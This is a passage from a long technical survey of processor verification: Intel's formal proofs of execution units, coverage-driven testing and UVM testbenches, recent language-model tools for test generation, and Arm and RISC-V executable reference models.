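The symbolic simulations took about an hour of computer time, but the people doing the proof needed three months of work, even though they already had libraries of proved facts about binary arithmetic. They had planned to check the addition and the rounding separately, but the formulas for the unrounded sum became enormous. They were surprised to find that checking both together was much easier.

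Kaivola and Narasimhan found no new errors in the Pentium 4 itself, because they started after testing and other formal work had already found the bugs. They did find some when they reused the proof on later versions of the chip. The proof also relied on assumptions, such as leaving out extremely small numbers in a special format because software handled them.

### Replacing testing on the Core i7

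Before the Core i7, Intel had used proof in addition to testing. On the Core i7, it tried using proof instead of testing for the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out the calculations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) described the result in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*.

The cluster handled more than 2,700 microinstructions, covering integer and floating-point arithmetic, memory addresses and jumps, and it could run two programs at once. The team proved that each microinstruction gave the right result. They also verified the control logic and the paths that pass a fresh result straight to the next instruction, and showed that stored values changed only when they were supposed to. For the control logic, the engineers had to find statements that were true when the chip started and stayed true after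 every clock cycle. They ended up with about 800, largely because the chip switched off the clocks in idle parts to save power.

Intel still did some testing. The team simulated the cluster extensively at first to get basic functions working, and did a moderate amount of stress testing. It then dropped coverage-driven testing (random tests steered toward a list of situations), which was the main method elsewhere on the chip. Full-chip simulation continued as usual.

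The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. The paper compares this to a typical testing team for a cluster, "perhaps slightly on the high side". The proofs needed only a fraction of the computing that simulation would have used, and the engineers reran a selection of them every night and all of them every week. The team's effort is not a fair guide to what a newcomer would need, because the team had inherited proofs, code and experience from several earlier processors.

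The paper does not say how many bugs the team found, but it does describe five that it missed.

| Bug | Who caught it | Why the proof missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing a particular result that represented negative infinity | Engineers testing silicon | The specification allowed any behaviour there |
| One program's mode setting overwrote the other's when both sent one at once | Engineers testing silicon | Nobody had finished that proof before tapeout |
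| Wrong type of error reported for certain memory accesses | Engineers testing silicon | The cluster followed its agreed protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| Precision flag raised when it should not have been | Full-chip simulation | The specification and the RTL both came from an earlier chip and lacked the same change |
| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | Nobody had finished that proof |

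Three of the cluster's bugs reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster on the chip. That is a good result, but execution units are the best case for this method, and other clusters had no equivalent trial. The three cases that were not simply unfinished work all came from wrong specifications. The precision-flag bug is the most worrying because the proof checked the design against a description containing the same mistake, much as the Pentium's checksum had.

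The team partly guarded against its own errors by having software turn every assumption in the proofs into an automatic check during full-chip simulation. For example, if a proof assumed that two signals were never on together, the check alerted the engineers when a simulation turned both on at once. The checks caught violations often enough that Kaivola and colleagues called them extremely useful.

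### Why proof did not take over the rest of the chip

In 2003, Schubert's model-checking tools could handle pieces of logic with hundreds of inputs and storage elements, while the chip had tens of millions of transistors. To verify anything bigger, engineers had to break a property into smaller ones and prove that together they implied it. The original proof for the unit that schedules instructions consisted of hundreds of smaller specifications.

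These decompositions followed the structure of the design, so they broke when designers changed it. One proof about the memory unit took about 12 person-quarters, and the logic in the next version of the chip was so different that adapting the proof was impractical. Schubert's team instead used a newer form of symbolic simulation, which took five person-quarters on that version and one and a half on the version after. The newer method also let them prove that the scheduler would pick the oldest ready instruction, whereas previously they had shown only that it would pick one of the ready instructions if there were any.

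Formal tools kept improving, but Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, a talk on Intel's work, said that their capacity was not growing as fast as the size and complexity of designs. He showed a project with 3.5 million lines of RTL, where designers had changed 250,000 lines in a single week. He still described decompositions as very fragile.

Cost also discouraged a gradual switch from testing to proof. Kaivola and colleagues pointed out that thorough testing finds most of the bugs before anyone attempts a proof. Adding a little formal work then finds nothing new, and adding a lot finds a few rare bugs at great expense. Combining the two methods in one area saves less than it might seem, because testers use their list of situations to find problems nobody thought of, so they still have to test the parts already proved. Large savings come only from replacing testing altogether,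 which is a harder decision for a project manager.

Some kinds of proof became routine. According to Seger, by 2015 Intel ran every design in full through equivalence checking, which proves that the circuit schematics match the RTL, and ordinary design engineers could use the tools themselves. Intel also routinely verified more than 3,000 microinstructions in the execution cluster. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) described full formal verification of execution units as standard practice on virtually all Core processors over the previous two decades.

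### Somebody has to write the property

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would have to write down what the circuit should do. That's fairly easy for multiplication, since the floating-point standard defines the right answer, but not for the parts of the chip specified mostly in English. Engineers also have to describe how the neighbouring parts behave, and O'Leary said the effort of writing these descriptions limited the use of formal methods. By 2016 Intel's specifications and proof scripts for arithmetic alone ran to more than a million lines.

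A proof also covers only the properties that someone has written down. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which could extract secret data from processors that computed correct results. Intel had been proving its execution units correct for years, but those proofs did not cover data leaks. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used the same symbolic simulation to look for leaks and found potential ones that Intel had not known about. The method had always been capable of this, but someone first had to specify leaks as something to check.

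Language models could reduce the work of drafting properties from English documents and repairing proofs after a design change. Proof tools would reject an invalid proof however it was written, but they would accept a valid proof of the wrong property. If a model drafts a property by reading the RTL, the property may describe what the circuit already does, including its bugs. The bugs that got past the Core i7 proofs suggest that engineers would need to check drafted properties against a source independent of the design. They could start by running the properties as checks in simulation, as Intel did with its assumptions.

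## Coverage and the shared testbench standard: deciding when to stop testing

Outside the Core i7's execution cluster, Intel kept using coverage-driven verification, the method most chip teams use. A proof is finished when the software accepts it, but random testing has no natural end, so a team needs another reason to stop.

### The loop

For a long time engineers wrote most tests by hand and stored the right answer with each one. DEC instead tested its Alpha 21164 processor mainly with random programs, because they produced combinations of events that nobody would have thought of. *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?*, a 1996 conference paper by Kantrowitz and Noack, described two problems with this: nobody knew in advance what a random program should compute, or which parts of the chip it had exercised after it ran.

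Coverage-driven verification deals with both problems in a loop:

1. Engineers read the specification and list the situations that the tests should produce.
2. They write constraints, which are rules for what counts as a legal input, and a program picks random inputs that obey them.
3. Checkers compare the design's behaviour with what it should have done.
4. Monitors record which of the listed situations occurred.
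5. Engineers study the situations that never occurred, known as coverage holes. They then adjust the constraints, repair the testbench or correct the list, and run the tests again.

DEC's engineers found a simple coverage hole this way. The system around the Alpha chip could take a varying number of clock cycles to acknowledge a command. A table of their simulations showed 189 acknowledgements after three cycles and 271 after four, but none after one, so they changed the settings of the random generator. Another table counted the commands sent to a cache by the state of the block that received them. One combination that was supposed to be impossible had occurred four times, which led the team to a design bug.

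The simulator can measure code coverage without a list. Line coverage is the share of RTL lines that ran at least once, branch coverage is the share of alternatives taken at each decision, and toggle coverage is the share of signals that changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Code coverage is easy to collect, but it cannot reveal missing code, because the tests can run every line even if the designer forgot a feature. Kantrowitz and Noack used toggle coverage only as a rough guide, because a signal can change without the test really using the logic behind it.

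Functional coverage is the list engineers wrote in the first step, so it depends on their judgement. When the list combines several features, engineers call it cross coverage.

### A memory controller with 96 combinations

A memory controller passes a processor's read and write requests to memory chips. The chips are divided into banks, each bank can have one row of data open at a time, and the controller must regularly refresh the stored charge. An engineer might list four features of each request:

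- whether it is a read or a write (2 values)
- which bank it goes to (8)
- whether the row it needs is open, a different row is open, or none is (3)
- whether a refresh is due (2)

Eight well-chosen requests could cover all 15 of these values. But a bug may appear only with a particular combination of them, such as a write to a bank with the wrong row open just as a refresh falls due. There are 2 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations.

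Suppose the generator chooses the first three features evenly, and a refresh is due for only one request in 100. Each of the 48 combinations with a refresh then comes up about once in 4,800 requests. The table gives the average number of random requests needed, both in this case and when the engineer changes the constraints so that a refresh is due half the time.

| Combinations produced | Refresh due for 1 request in 100 | Refresh due for 1 in 2 |
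|---|---|---|
| 91 of 96 (95 percent) | about 10,400 | about 275 |
| 95 of 96 | about 16,600 | about 400 |
| All 96 | about 21,400 | about 490 |

With the original constraints, the last five combinations take just over half of all the requests because the generator keeps repeating combinations it has already covered. When only one combination is missing, 4,799 requests in 4,800 add no coverage. Changing one constraint makes the whole job about 43 times shorter, which is why engineers examine the uncovered combinations instead of just running more tests.

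Sometimes running more random tests does not increase coverage. *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) reports that raising the number of random tests on a small benchmark circuit from 150 to 6,000 left branch coverage at about 27 percent.

The list can also grow too long. If the engineer wants every combination for two requests in a row, the list has 96 × 96 = 9,216 entries. Intel's team for Banias, a laptop processor, tried something similar with pairs of bus transactions and got a list of several million entries. According to Gluska's 2003 paper, *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, the holes in it did not point to any clear problem, and the team replaced it with several smaller lists. DEC set its limit in advance. It aimed to produce each event that interrupts a program alone and each pair of these events together,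 but not every group of three.

### When to stop

A project usually sets its coverage targets before tapeout, and engineers call meeting them "closure." The targets are a matter of choice. Intel, for example, taped out the Pentium 4 with a quarter of its multi-unit conditions still not produced in testing. According to *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (2026), projects now typically require at least 98 percent code coverage. Random tests quickly reach 80 to 85 percent, and the rest takes weeks to months of manual work.

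Much of this work is deciding which holes don't matter. If the system around the memory controller never writes to bank 7, then 6 of the 96 combinations can't happen, and coverage can't rise above 94 percent however long the tests run. The engineers can record a waiver to remove those six from the count, but they have to be right about bank 7, because a mistaken waiver permanently hides a real hole.

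Mentor Graphics' *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015) cited a customer that spent 270 person-weeks analysing waivers for one design and 180 person-weeks writing the missing tests. Mentor was promoting tools that find unreachable code by proof, so it probably did not choose a typical case. But waivers could plausibly take more work than tests, since an engineer has to understand a piece of logic well to say that nothing can reach it.

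Teams also track how fast they find new bugs, and take comfort when the rate levels off. But a flat curve may mean either that the remaining risk is acceptable or that the testing is stuck, a co-originator of coverage-driven verification writes in *When is misalignment just a bug?*, an essay from Foretellix, which makes testing software for self-driving vehicles.

The second was true of at least one part of Banias. Gluska's team waited until the number of new bugs was falling before it began to measure functional coverage, because by then the RTL was stable and the engineers understood it. They listed 1.3 million conditions. By studying the ones that never occurred, they found 19 more bugs in the RTL, at least 10 of which would probably have escaped otherwise. Seventeen of the 19 were in the chip's most complex unit, which steered and decoded instructions. No other cluster had more than one.

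Coverage took about 12 percent of the verification staff's effort, which was a lot for 19 bugs. Gluska argued that it had other benefits, such as exposing faults in the test environments and forcing engineers to study the design closely. He blamed the low count on the team's decision, in most clusters, to measure coverage on parts that random tests had already tested thoroughly. The steer-and-decode unit was behind schedule, so the engineers cut its coverage list down to the risky features, which worked better.

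### What full coverage leaves out

In the last six months before Banias taped out, the team found 360 bugs, and 160 of them (44 percent) were in functions that the coverage list did not include. The team had left most of these functions, such as power saving and performance counters, until late in the project.

DEC found eight logic bugs in its first Alpha 21164 chips. Three involved bypasses, which are shortcuts that data takes through the chip under specific timing conditions. Kantrowitz and Noack admitted that they had never measured coverage of bypasses. One of the three bugs also required a particular cache block size and certain speeds of external cache, so a list of pairs might not have included it anyway.

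Another of the escaped bugs made the external cache's timing wrong by one cycle. The engineers had written a checker for this, but it did not work. A coverage monitor records only that a situation occurred, so it would have counted this one as covered even when the chip got the timing wrong.

### Planting bugs to test the tests

Engineers can measure some of what their tests miss by breaking the design on purpose. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the RTL, called mutants, each with one small change, such as an "and" where the designer wrote "or". The tests then run on each mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

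A mutant survives if the tests never run the altered logic, if they run it but the error never reaches an output, or if the error reaches an output that nobody checks. Code coverage detects only the first of these. Mutation scores also have a weakness, because some changes don't affect what the circuit does and no test could kill those mutants. *GateTruth* (2026) credits mutation testing to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who proposed it for software, and notes that researchers later used it to judge hardware testbenches.

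*VeriBugBench* (2026) measured what share of mutants the testbenches from a set of hardware projects could expose. The average was 36.0 percent, and adding inputs from a language model raised it only to 39.5 percent. The experiment compared each mutant's outputs with those of the correct design, so missing checks cannot explain the low scores. For each undetected mutant, either the inputs never brought the error to an output or the change was harmless.

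The most direct test of coverage is *Encarsia*, by Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025). They studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and found that all of them amounted to either a mixed-up signal or a faulty condition. They then planted bugs of both kinds in three processors and used formal methods to prove that each planted bug could change a program's result.

They used these bugs to test three processor fuzzers, which are programs that generate random instruction sequences and look for misbehaviour. Two of the fuzzers, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, measure coverage and keep the inputs that increase it. Each detected 41.67 percent of the planted bugs. Cascade, which does not use coverage, detected 40 percent and was much faster. When the researchers switched off coverage feedback in the first two, both found the same bugs. The choice of starting programs affected the results more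 than coverage feedback did.

Bölcskei and colleagues reran the experiment in a packaged version of the software and reported detecting three bugs that the original experiment had missed. They detected the same three with and without coverage feedback, so the comparison between the two did not change.

This does not contradict the experience with Banias, because the fuzzers used automatic measures based on the circuit's structure, while Gluska's engineers wrote their own list for a unit they knew to be risky. Bölcskei and colleagues suspect that modern processors do so much in parallel that almost any program increases structural coverage, which makes it a poor guide.

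Research on ordinary software gives another reason to be cautious about coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined test suites written by language models. When the models wrote tests from correct code, most coverage measures correlated moderately with detecting real bugs in comparisons between models. When the code already contained the bug, the correlation was weak in every comparison. Chip teams are in the second situation, because they measure coverage on a design whose bugs they have yet to find.

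### From rival languages to UVM

Hardware description languages such as Verilog were good for writing RTL, but in the 1990s they had no convenient way to generate constrained random inputs or record coverage. Companies created new languages for these tasks. Verisity sold a tool called Specman with its own language, *e*, which the Banias team used for its test environments. Another language, Vera, began at Sun Microsystems, and Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software, acquired it in 1998. Teams that had chosen one language could make little use of testbenches written in the other.

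Accellera, the industry's standards body, extended Verilog with constraints, coverage and object-oriented features. Much of this came from Vera, which Synopsys had donated. The IEEE, an engineering association, issued the extended language, SystemVerilog, as standard 1800 in 2005.

The rivalry then moved from languages to libraries. SystemVerilog supplied the features but did not standardise how to organise a testbench, so parts from different companies still did not fit together. Synopsys and Arm published the Verification Methodology Manual (VMM) in 2005. Synopsys' competitors Cadence and Mentor Graphics combined their libraries into the Open Verification Methodology (OVM) in 2008. Chip makers bought blocks and testbench parts from suppliers in both camps and did not want to maintain two systems.

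Accellera first worked out a way to run VMM and OVM parts side by side. It then based a common library on OVM and added ideas from VMM, including its method of modelling a chip's registers. The result was the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), which reached version 1.0 in 2011 and became IEEE standard 1800.2 in 2017.

### How a UVM testbench fits together

In a UVM testbench for the memory controller, a *sequence* creates a write request as data (write this value to bank 3, row 40), choosing the details at random within the constraints. A *sequencer* passes the request to a *driver*, which turns it into ones and zeros on the controller's input wires at the right clock cycles. A *monitor* watches the wires, reconstructs the request, and sends a copy to a *scoreboard* and a coverage collector. The scoreboard compares what the controller did with what it should have done, and the coverage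 collector marks the combination as covered.

UVM packages the sequencer, driver and monitor for one connection as an *agent*. Only the driver and monitor depend on how the wires behave, so a team can use the same agent for every block that has the same kind of bus, or buy it from a supplier. When the controller goes into a complete chip, the real processor sends the requests, so the engineers turn off the agent's sequencer and driver. They keep its monitor so that the checks and coverage from the block still work. A test can also replace a component, for example with a driver designed to send corrupted data, without changes to the rest of the testbench.

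The shared standard makes it easier to buy testbench parts and to hire engineers who already know the layout. How much work it saves overall is less clear. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) estimates that a new testbench for a moderately complex bridge, a block that connects two kinds of bus, still takes 3,000 to 8,000 lines of code and 40 to 100 hours of engineering. These figures come from practitioners' experience, not from measurement. Tools can generate the routine code from templates, but engineers still must decide what to check and what to cover for each design.

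Another limitation of UVM is that its testbenches run in a simulator. Engineers can't load a testbench made of software objects into an emulator or run it on a finished chip, where tests are usually C programs running on the chip's own processors, so they might write the same scenario once for each stage. Accellera addressed this in 2018 with the Portable Test and Stimulus Standard, or Portable Stimulus. An engineer describes the actions a system can perform, the data that passes between them and the resources they need. For the memory controller, one action might copy a block of data into memory and another might read it back. A tool finds legal orderings of these actions and generates UVM sequences for simulation or C code for emulation and silicon. Engineers still have to write the code that carries out each action on each platform.

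### Language models that write tests

UVM's structure is hard for language models too. In *From Concept to Practice* (2025), researchers asked general-purpose models to write one UVM component at a time, with the rest of the testbench supplied. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded 34.54 percent of the time. UVM², the system the researchers built for the task, averaged 89.70 percent. On nine designs, its testbenches reached 87.44 percent code coverage and 89.58 percent functional coverage.

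*HAVEN* (2026) reached slightly higher coverage on the same nine designs, at 91.0 and 90.7 percent. It builds every UVM component from templates, so the language model does not write SystemVerilog freely. Across a wider set of 19 designs, it cost an average of $0.37 per testbench. That is very cheap, but random tests already reach most of this coverage, and the slow part comes afterwards.

Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026) studied this slow part in *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification*. They tested CovAgent, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 19 designs of 101 to 8,580 lines. The agent reads the specification and the code, writes inputs, runs the simulator, studies the coverage holes and tries again. They compared it with a baseline, OpenAI's general coding agent running the same model.

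Both agents reached 100 percent code coverage on 12 of the 13 easier designs, but CovAgent used far less computing. On the six harder designs, CovAgent mostly levelled off between 96 and 99 percent. Coverage rose steeply to about 95 percent, and much of the work went into the small gains after that, much as it does for human engineers.

Patel and colleagues also had a verification expert examine why some points remained uncovered. Fewer than 7 percent of them were impossible or impractical to reach. Most of the others needed a long, correctly ordered exchange of signals, or several units working together at once. For example, a controller for the CAN network used in cars responds only to messages with exactly the right bits at the right times. The agent could explain what was missing but failed to build the messages. A stronger model might do better, since the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 29.9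 percentage points lower on this design.

The study did not count bugs, so it cannot show whether the extra coverage made the designs safer. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) tested for 90 bugs that researchers had planted in three processors. Without guidance, a language model reached 61.4 percent condition coverage on one of the processors and detected no bugs. Three existing fuzzers that did not use language models reached between 72 and 80 percent. With feedback about both coverage and likely bugs, the language-model system reached 89.2 percent. Because it used both kinds of feedback, this result gives little evidence about the effect of coverage alone.

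*SymbFuzz* (2025) is better evidence that coverage and the number of bugs found can rise together, although it does not use a language model. It works out mathematically which inputs would reach unexplored parts of a processor. It covered more than 20,000 more functional points than earlier fuzzers, and it found all the bugs they had found plus 14 new ones. The tools also differed in ways other than coverage, so higher coverage may not be why it found more bugs.

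Proof tools also measure coverage, meaning how much of a design's behaviour the properties examine. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) reports that language-model agents increased this coverage by roughly 10 to 20 percent, but on some designs the tool could prove a smaller share of the model-written properties.

*Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) gives the clearest account of what can go wrong. In every logged run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised functional coverage to 100 percent within eight attempts on three small designs, which had started at 91.7, 88.9 and 67.4 percent. There was no baseline, so it is unclear whether more random testing would have done as well.

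One of the designs was a queue that passes data between two parts of a chip with different clocks. The only bug found was in Vedantam's own testbench, which he had been using for more than 50 days. It timed its reads by the wrong clock, which caused data errors. A separate monitor that checked the data as it moved through the queue revealed the bug, not the language model or the coverage report. That monitor did not check the tests the model wrote, apart from one that Vedantam checked by hand.

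Most verification teams already use some form of AI, though Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly. If a model also writes the checks, those can be wrong too. *CovR* (2026) trained a model to produce a wider variety of inputs, and one test used a 16-bit register with a separate write switch for each half. With only one switch on, the design correctly changed that half and kept the other. The test exposed a bug in the reference model, which another AI system had written to supply the expected answers. That model copied the new byte into both halves.

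## Arm and RISC-V reference models: knowing the right answer

The CovR test exposed a faulty reference model only because the design got the answer right. If the design had also copied the new byte into both halves of the register, the results would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the error.

Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should compute, processor teams need a reference model to supply the answers. It is usually an instruction-set simulator, which executes one instruction at a time and tracks the registers and memory, without modeling a pipeline or clock. A real processor overlaps and reorders instructions to save time, but a program running alone should get the same results as if the processor had executed them one by one. Engineers can therefore check the processor's results against the simulator's.

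### Comparing after every instruction

In step-and-compare, the testbench runs the same program on the RTL and on the simulator. Each time the RTL finishes an instruction, the simulator executes that instruction too, and the testbench compares the registers.

*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) described a bug that this comparison could reveal, in an unreleased Arm processor that could start two instructions at once. Its forwarding paths passed new results straight to later instructions. If a conditional instruction's condition was false, the processor should have ignored that instruction's result, but a later instruction could still receive it. The shortest program that triggered the bug had five instructions.

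The table shows the pattern with invented values. At the start, r0 holds 3, r1 holds 5, r2 holds 10 and r3 holds 7.

| Instruction | Simulator | Faulty design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare r0 with 0 | not equal | not equal |
| 2. If equal, r1 = r2 + r3 | r1 stays 5 | r1 stays 5 |
| 3. r4 = r2 + 1 | r4 = 11 | r4 = 11 |
| 4. r6 = r4 + 1 | r6 = 12 | r6 = 12 |
| 5. r5 = r1 + 1 | r5 = 6 | r5 = 18 |

The testbench reports a mismatch at the fifth instruction. The engineer can see that r1 is correct and that 18 is one more than 17, the sum that the second instruction should have discarded. This suggests a bug in the forwarding paths.

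Comparing registers only at the end of the program would take less work, but a later instruction might have overwritten r5 by then. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) notes that comparing at every step slows the simulation and requires engineers to find the registers in the RTL of each new processor. Finding them takes considerable effort in an out-of-order design, which may hold several versions of the same register at once.

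### Making Arm's manual executable

Arm designs processors and publishes manuals that define what every instruction does. In slides, Arm (2016) describes its specification as "correct by definition", but also asks whether it matches the behaviour of all Arm processors. To check this, engineers needed a specification they could run.

*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to produce a reference model. The manuals for Arm's application processors and microcontrollers had more than 6,000 pages and 50,000 lines of pseudocode, which looks like a program but is meant for human readers. Reid's team worked out consistent rules for the pseudocode by experimenting and negotiating with the architects, and wrote tools to run it. Correcting the syntax and type errors changed about 12 percent of the lines, though few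 of these errors would have confused a person.

Filling the gaps took more work. In some places the pseudocode had only a comment instead of a calculation. The basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English, scattered through the manual. The system registers, which control features such as memory protection, surprised the team most. Some of them do not always return the last value written, such as a timer that keeps counting down.

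The team then ran the specification through the tests Arm uses on its processors. The 64-bit architecture alone had more than 11,000 test programs, totalling 2.5 billion instructions. Running them would take one computer about six days at the team's eventual speed of roughly 5,000 instructions a second. The specification passed every test of ordinary instructions, and 98 to 100 percent in each category of system tests. These figures leave out the tests for debugging features and for multiple processors, which made up just under half of the total.

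Running the specification also showed what the tests had missed. One floating-point test used inputs that gave +0.0 but none that gave −0.0, so it missed one of the rounding cases. Arm's test developers now routinely measure how much of the specification their tests cover.

### Proving processors against the manual

Reid and his colleagues used the executable specification in a method called ISA-Formal. A tool translates the specification into Verilog so that a commercial model checker can compare it directly with a processor's RTL. The processor starts with an empty pipeline, and the model checker considers every possible sequence of instructions up to a certain length, followed by the instruction being tested, such as an addition. As in step-and-compare, it reads the registers just before and just after the addition takes effect and checks that the change matches the specification, but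 it does this for all the sequences at once.

Arm ran a separate check for each class of instruction, which split the work into thousands of small proofs that could run on many computers. Separate checks also helped engineers find the cause of a failure. If only the branch instructions failed, for example, engineers did not need to examine the adder.

In early trials, engineers wrote about a dozen of these checks by hand, and the model checker found the five-instruction forwarding bug after two minutes. Another check found a bug in a processor that sometimes fused two neighbouring instructions into one, but wrongly allowed this for one instruction. Engineers had tested that fusion happened when it should, but it is much harder to test that it never happens when it shouldn't. The method also found a bug in an out-of-order design before that processor could load data from memory. The bug appeared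 when the processor ran out of free registers.

Reid and colleagues had applied the method to eight processors by 2016 and found bugs in all of them, although they published only percentages, not totals. Arm's engineers had to write about 2,500 lines of supporting code for a typical processor, mainly to locate the registers and follow each instruction through the pipeline. In slides, Arm (2017) listed eight Cortex processors that it had checked this way, from microcontrollers to application processors.

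The proofs covered only sequences up to the chosen length. They also left out the arithmetic inside the floating-point unit and the workings of the memory system, which Arm checked by other methods. One shortcut was to assume that the floating-point unit's answers were right and check only that they reached the right instruction. Even so, floating-point and vector instructions accounted for the largest share of the bugs found, 25 percent, because the logic around the unit was wrong.

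### Bugs in the specification

Arm's specification could contain mistakes, as some of the specifications behind the Core i7 proofs had. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, looked for errors in the microcontroller specification by writing a second, much shorter description of what it should guarantee. He wrote 59 properties and invariants (statements that must always remain true) and used an automatic solver to check whether the specification satisfied them. One property was that a processor cannot be both halted by a debugger and locked up after a serious fault.

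Reid began with a bug that the architects already knew about. He asked them how they could tell it had occurred, but didn't ask what had caused it. He turned their answer into a property, and the solver rediscovered the bug and confirmed that the architects' fix worked.

He found twelve bugs in all, including two that affected security, and Arm fixed them. The most serious was in the version without the optional security features, where every memory access should count as non-secure, but the solver found a case where the specification treated one as secure. None of the twelve had affected actual processors, partly because Arm's engineers also had the English text and the test suites to work from.

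The English text had problems too. One rule gave the value of the program counter (the register holding the address of the current instruction) when a processor locks up. The solver found a value four higher. The rule's author had meant the value seen by a debugger, which for historical reasons is four less than the value a program sees.

### Sail and Spike

Anyone may implement the RISC-V instruction set, so many independent teams build RISC-V processors and need the same reference. In *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019) specified RISC-V in Sail, a language designed for describing instruction sets. The model was a few thousand lines long, compared with about 23,000 for the model of Arm's application processors, and was complete enough to boot Linux.

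Engineers can use one Sail specification for both testing and proof. In *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues worked on CHERI, which adds hardware checks to limit the memory a program can reach. They generated emulators from the formal model and used the emulators' results as the right answers when testing hardware.

Gao (2021) translated the CHERI version of the RISC-V specification into properties for a model checker, and proved more than 80 instructions correct on the open-source core CHERI-Flute. The work exposed several previously unknown bugs, but the proofs left out the caches, memory and branch predictor. Ploix (2026) presented work from lowRISC, an open-source chip developer, that extends Arm's ISA-Formal to another open core, CVA6-CHERI. Ploix's slides describe the result as "fully convergent", meaning that the proofs hold for programs of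 any length.

Spike is a widely used open-source simulator for RISC-V. Most processor fuzzers run random programs on an open core and on a simulator like Spike, and flag any difference for investigation. *TheHuzz* (Kande, Crump and colleagues, 2022), for example, introduced a fuzzer that compares processors with reference models to find bugs that software could exploit. A difference doesn't always mean a bug in the core. Bölcskei and colleagues, who planted bugs in open processors to test these tools, warned about false positives.

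### When the reference can't decide

Some differences between a simulator and a processor are allowed. Arm labels certain instruction patterns "UNPREDICTABLE", and a processor may do almost anything with them that its current privileges allow. The simulator has to choose some behaviour too, but its choice is no more correct than the processor's. Reid found that many of Arm's microcontroller tests depended on such behaviour and nobody had noticed. When the model checker reported a bug involving an unpredictable instruction whose condition was false, his own team wrongly assumed the instruction should do nothing. The architects had recently clarified that the processor could do anything even then, so its behaviour was correct.

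Interrupts are hard to check because their timing matters. When a keyboard or timer interrupts a processor, the processor stops what it is doing and runs other code. A simulator that doesn't model timing can't predict which instruction the design will have reached by then. Testbenches usually watch where the design takes the interrupt and make the simulator take it at the same point. They can then compare everything that follows, but they need a separate check that the design responded in time. *MorFuzz* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer built around this general idea of bringing the simulator back into step with the design.

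The right answer is harder still to specify when several cores share memory. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the instructions ran one at a time, with each core's instructions in order, at least one core would read 1. On Arm and RISC-V processors both can read 0, because each core can hold its write in a buffer while it goes on to its read. All four combinations of results are legal, so a reference that gives a single answer will sometimes reject a correct design. The reference has to work out every permitted result, and the number of possible orderings grows quickly with program length. Reid's specification did not cover the rules for shared memory, and in 2017 he noted that researchers still disagreed about the best way to formalise them.

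A reference model that contains the designer's own misreading won't catch the resulting bug. Arm's engineers came close to this when the pseudocode and the English text disagreed about one point. A test followed the pseudocode and Arm's reference simulator followed the English, so the test failed. Somebody changed the test to match the simulator, after which both gave the same wrong answer. The test failed again when Reid's team ran the specification, and the architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right. Comparing more sources helps only if people wrote them independently, which is why Reid made his 2017 properties look as different as possible from the specification.

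### Programs that fail to finish

Solt and colleagues designed the Cascade fuzzer to avoid comparing registers while the processor runs. They had found that the median DifuzzRTL program executed only 1.7 percent of its random instructions, because a random jump soon took it somewhere useless.

Cascade generates a random program whose path is fixed in advance, and runs it once on a simulator to find what value each register will hold. It then rewrites the jumps so that their destinations depend on those values. Suppose r5 should hold 6 and the next block of code is at address 4096. Cascade can add 4090 to r5 and jump to the result. The faulty processor in the earlier table, with 18 in r5, would jump to 4108 instead and skip three four-byte instructions. Later jumps depend on what those instructions should have computed, so they would probably go wrong too, and the program would never reach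 its end. The testbench only has to check whether the program finishes.

Solt and colleagues tested six open RISC-V processors and reported 37 new bugs in five of them, which they said was more than all earlier processor fuzzers had found together. The abstract of *Cascade* counts 28 CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, while the paper's introduction and the project's web page count 29. The bugs ranged from wrong results and hangs to inaccurate performance counters, so the total is a poor guide to how serious they were.

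Cascade still needs a reference, because it uses the simulator to build each program. If the simulator and the processor share an error, the program will finish normally. Cascade can also miss a wrong value that never affects a jump, unless the value is still in a register at the end and the engineer has turned on an optional final check. A program finishing normally also doesn't show whether the processor leaked a secret while running it.

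### What a reference model requires

Somebody first has to write a complete specification that a computer can run. This took Arm five years, even though it already had detailed pseudocode when it started. The specification also has to determine, for every input, either one right answer or a definite set of permitted answers. This is possible for addition but not for most of what people ask an AI model.

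Instruction sets meet both conditions unusually well because software written by outsiders depends on them. Much of the rest of a chip does not meet them. For example, an instruction set doesn't determine which data a cache should discard first or when an idle unit should stop its clock. For those parts, a verification team usually has to write its own model from the same English documents that the designers used.

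## Reused blocks that fail when they are put together

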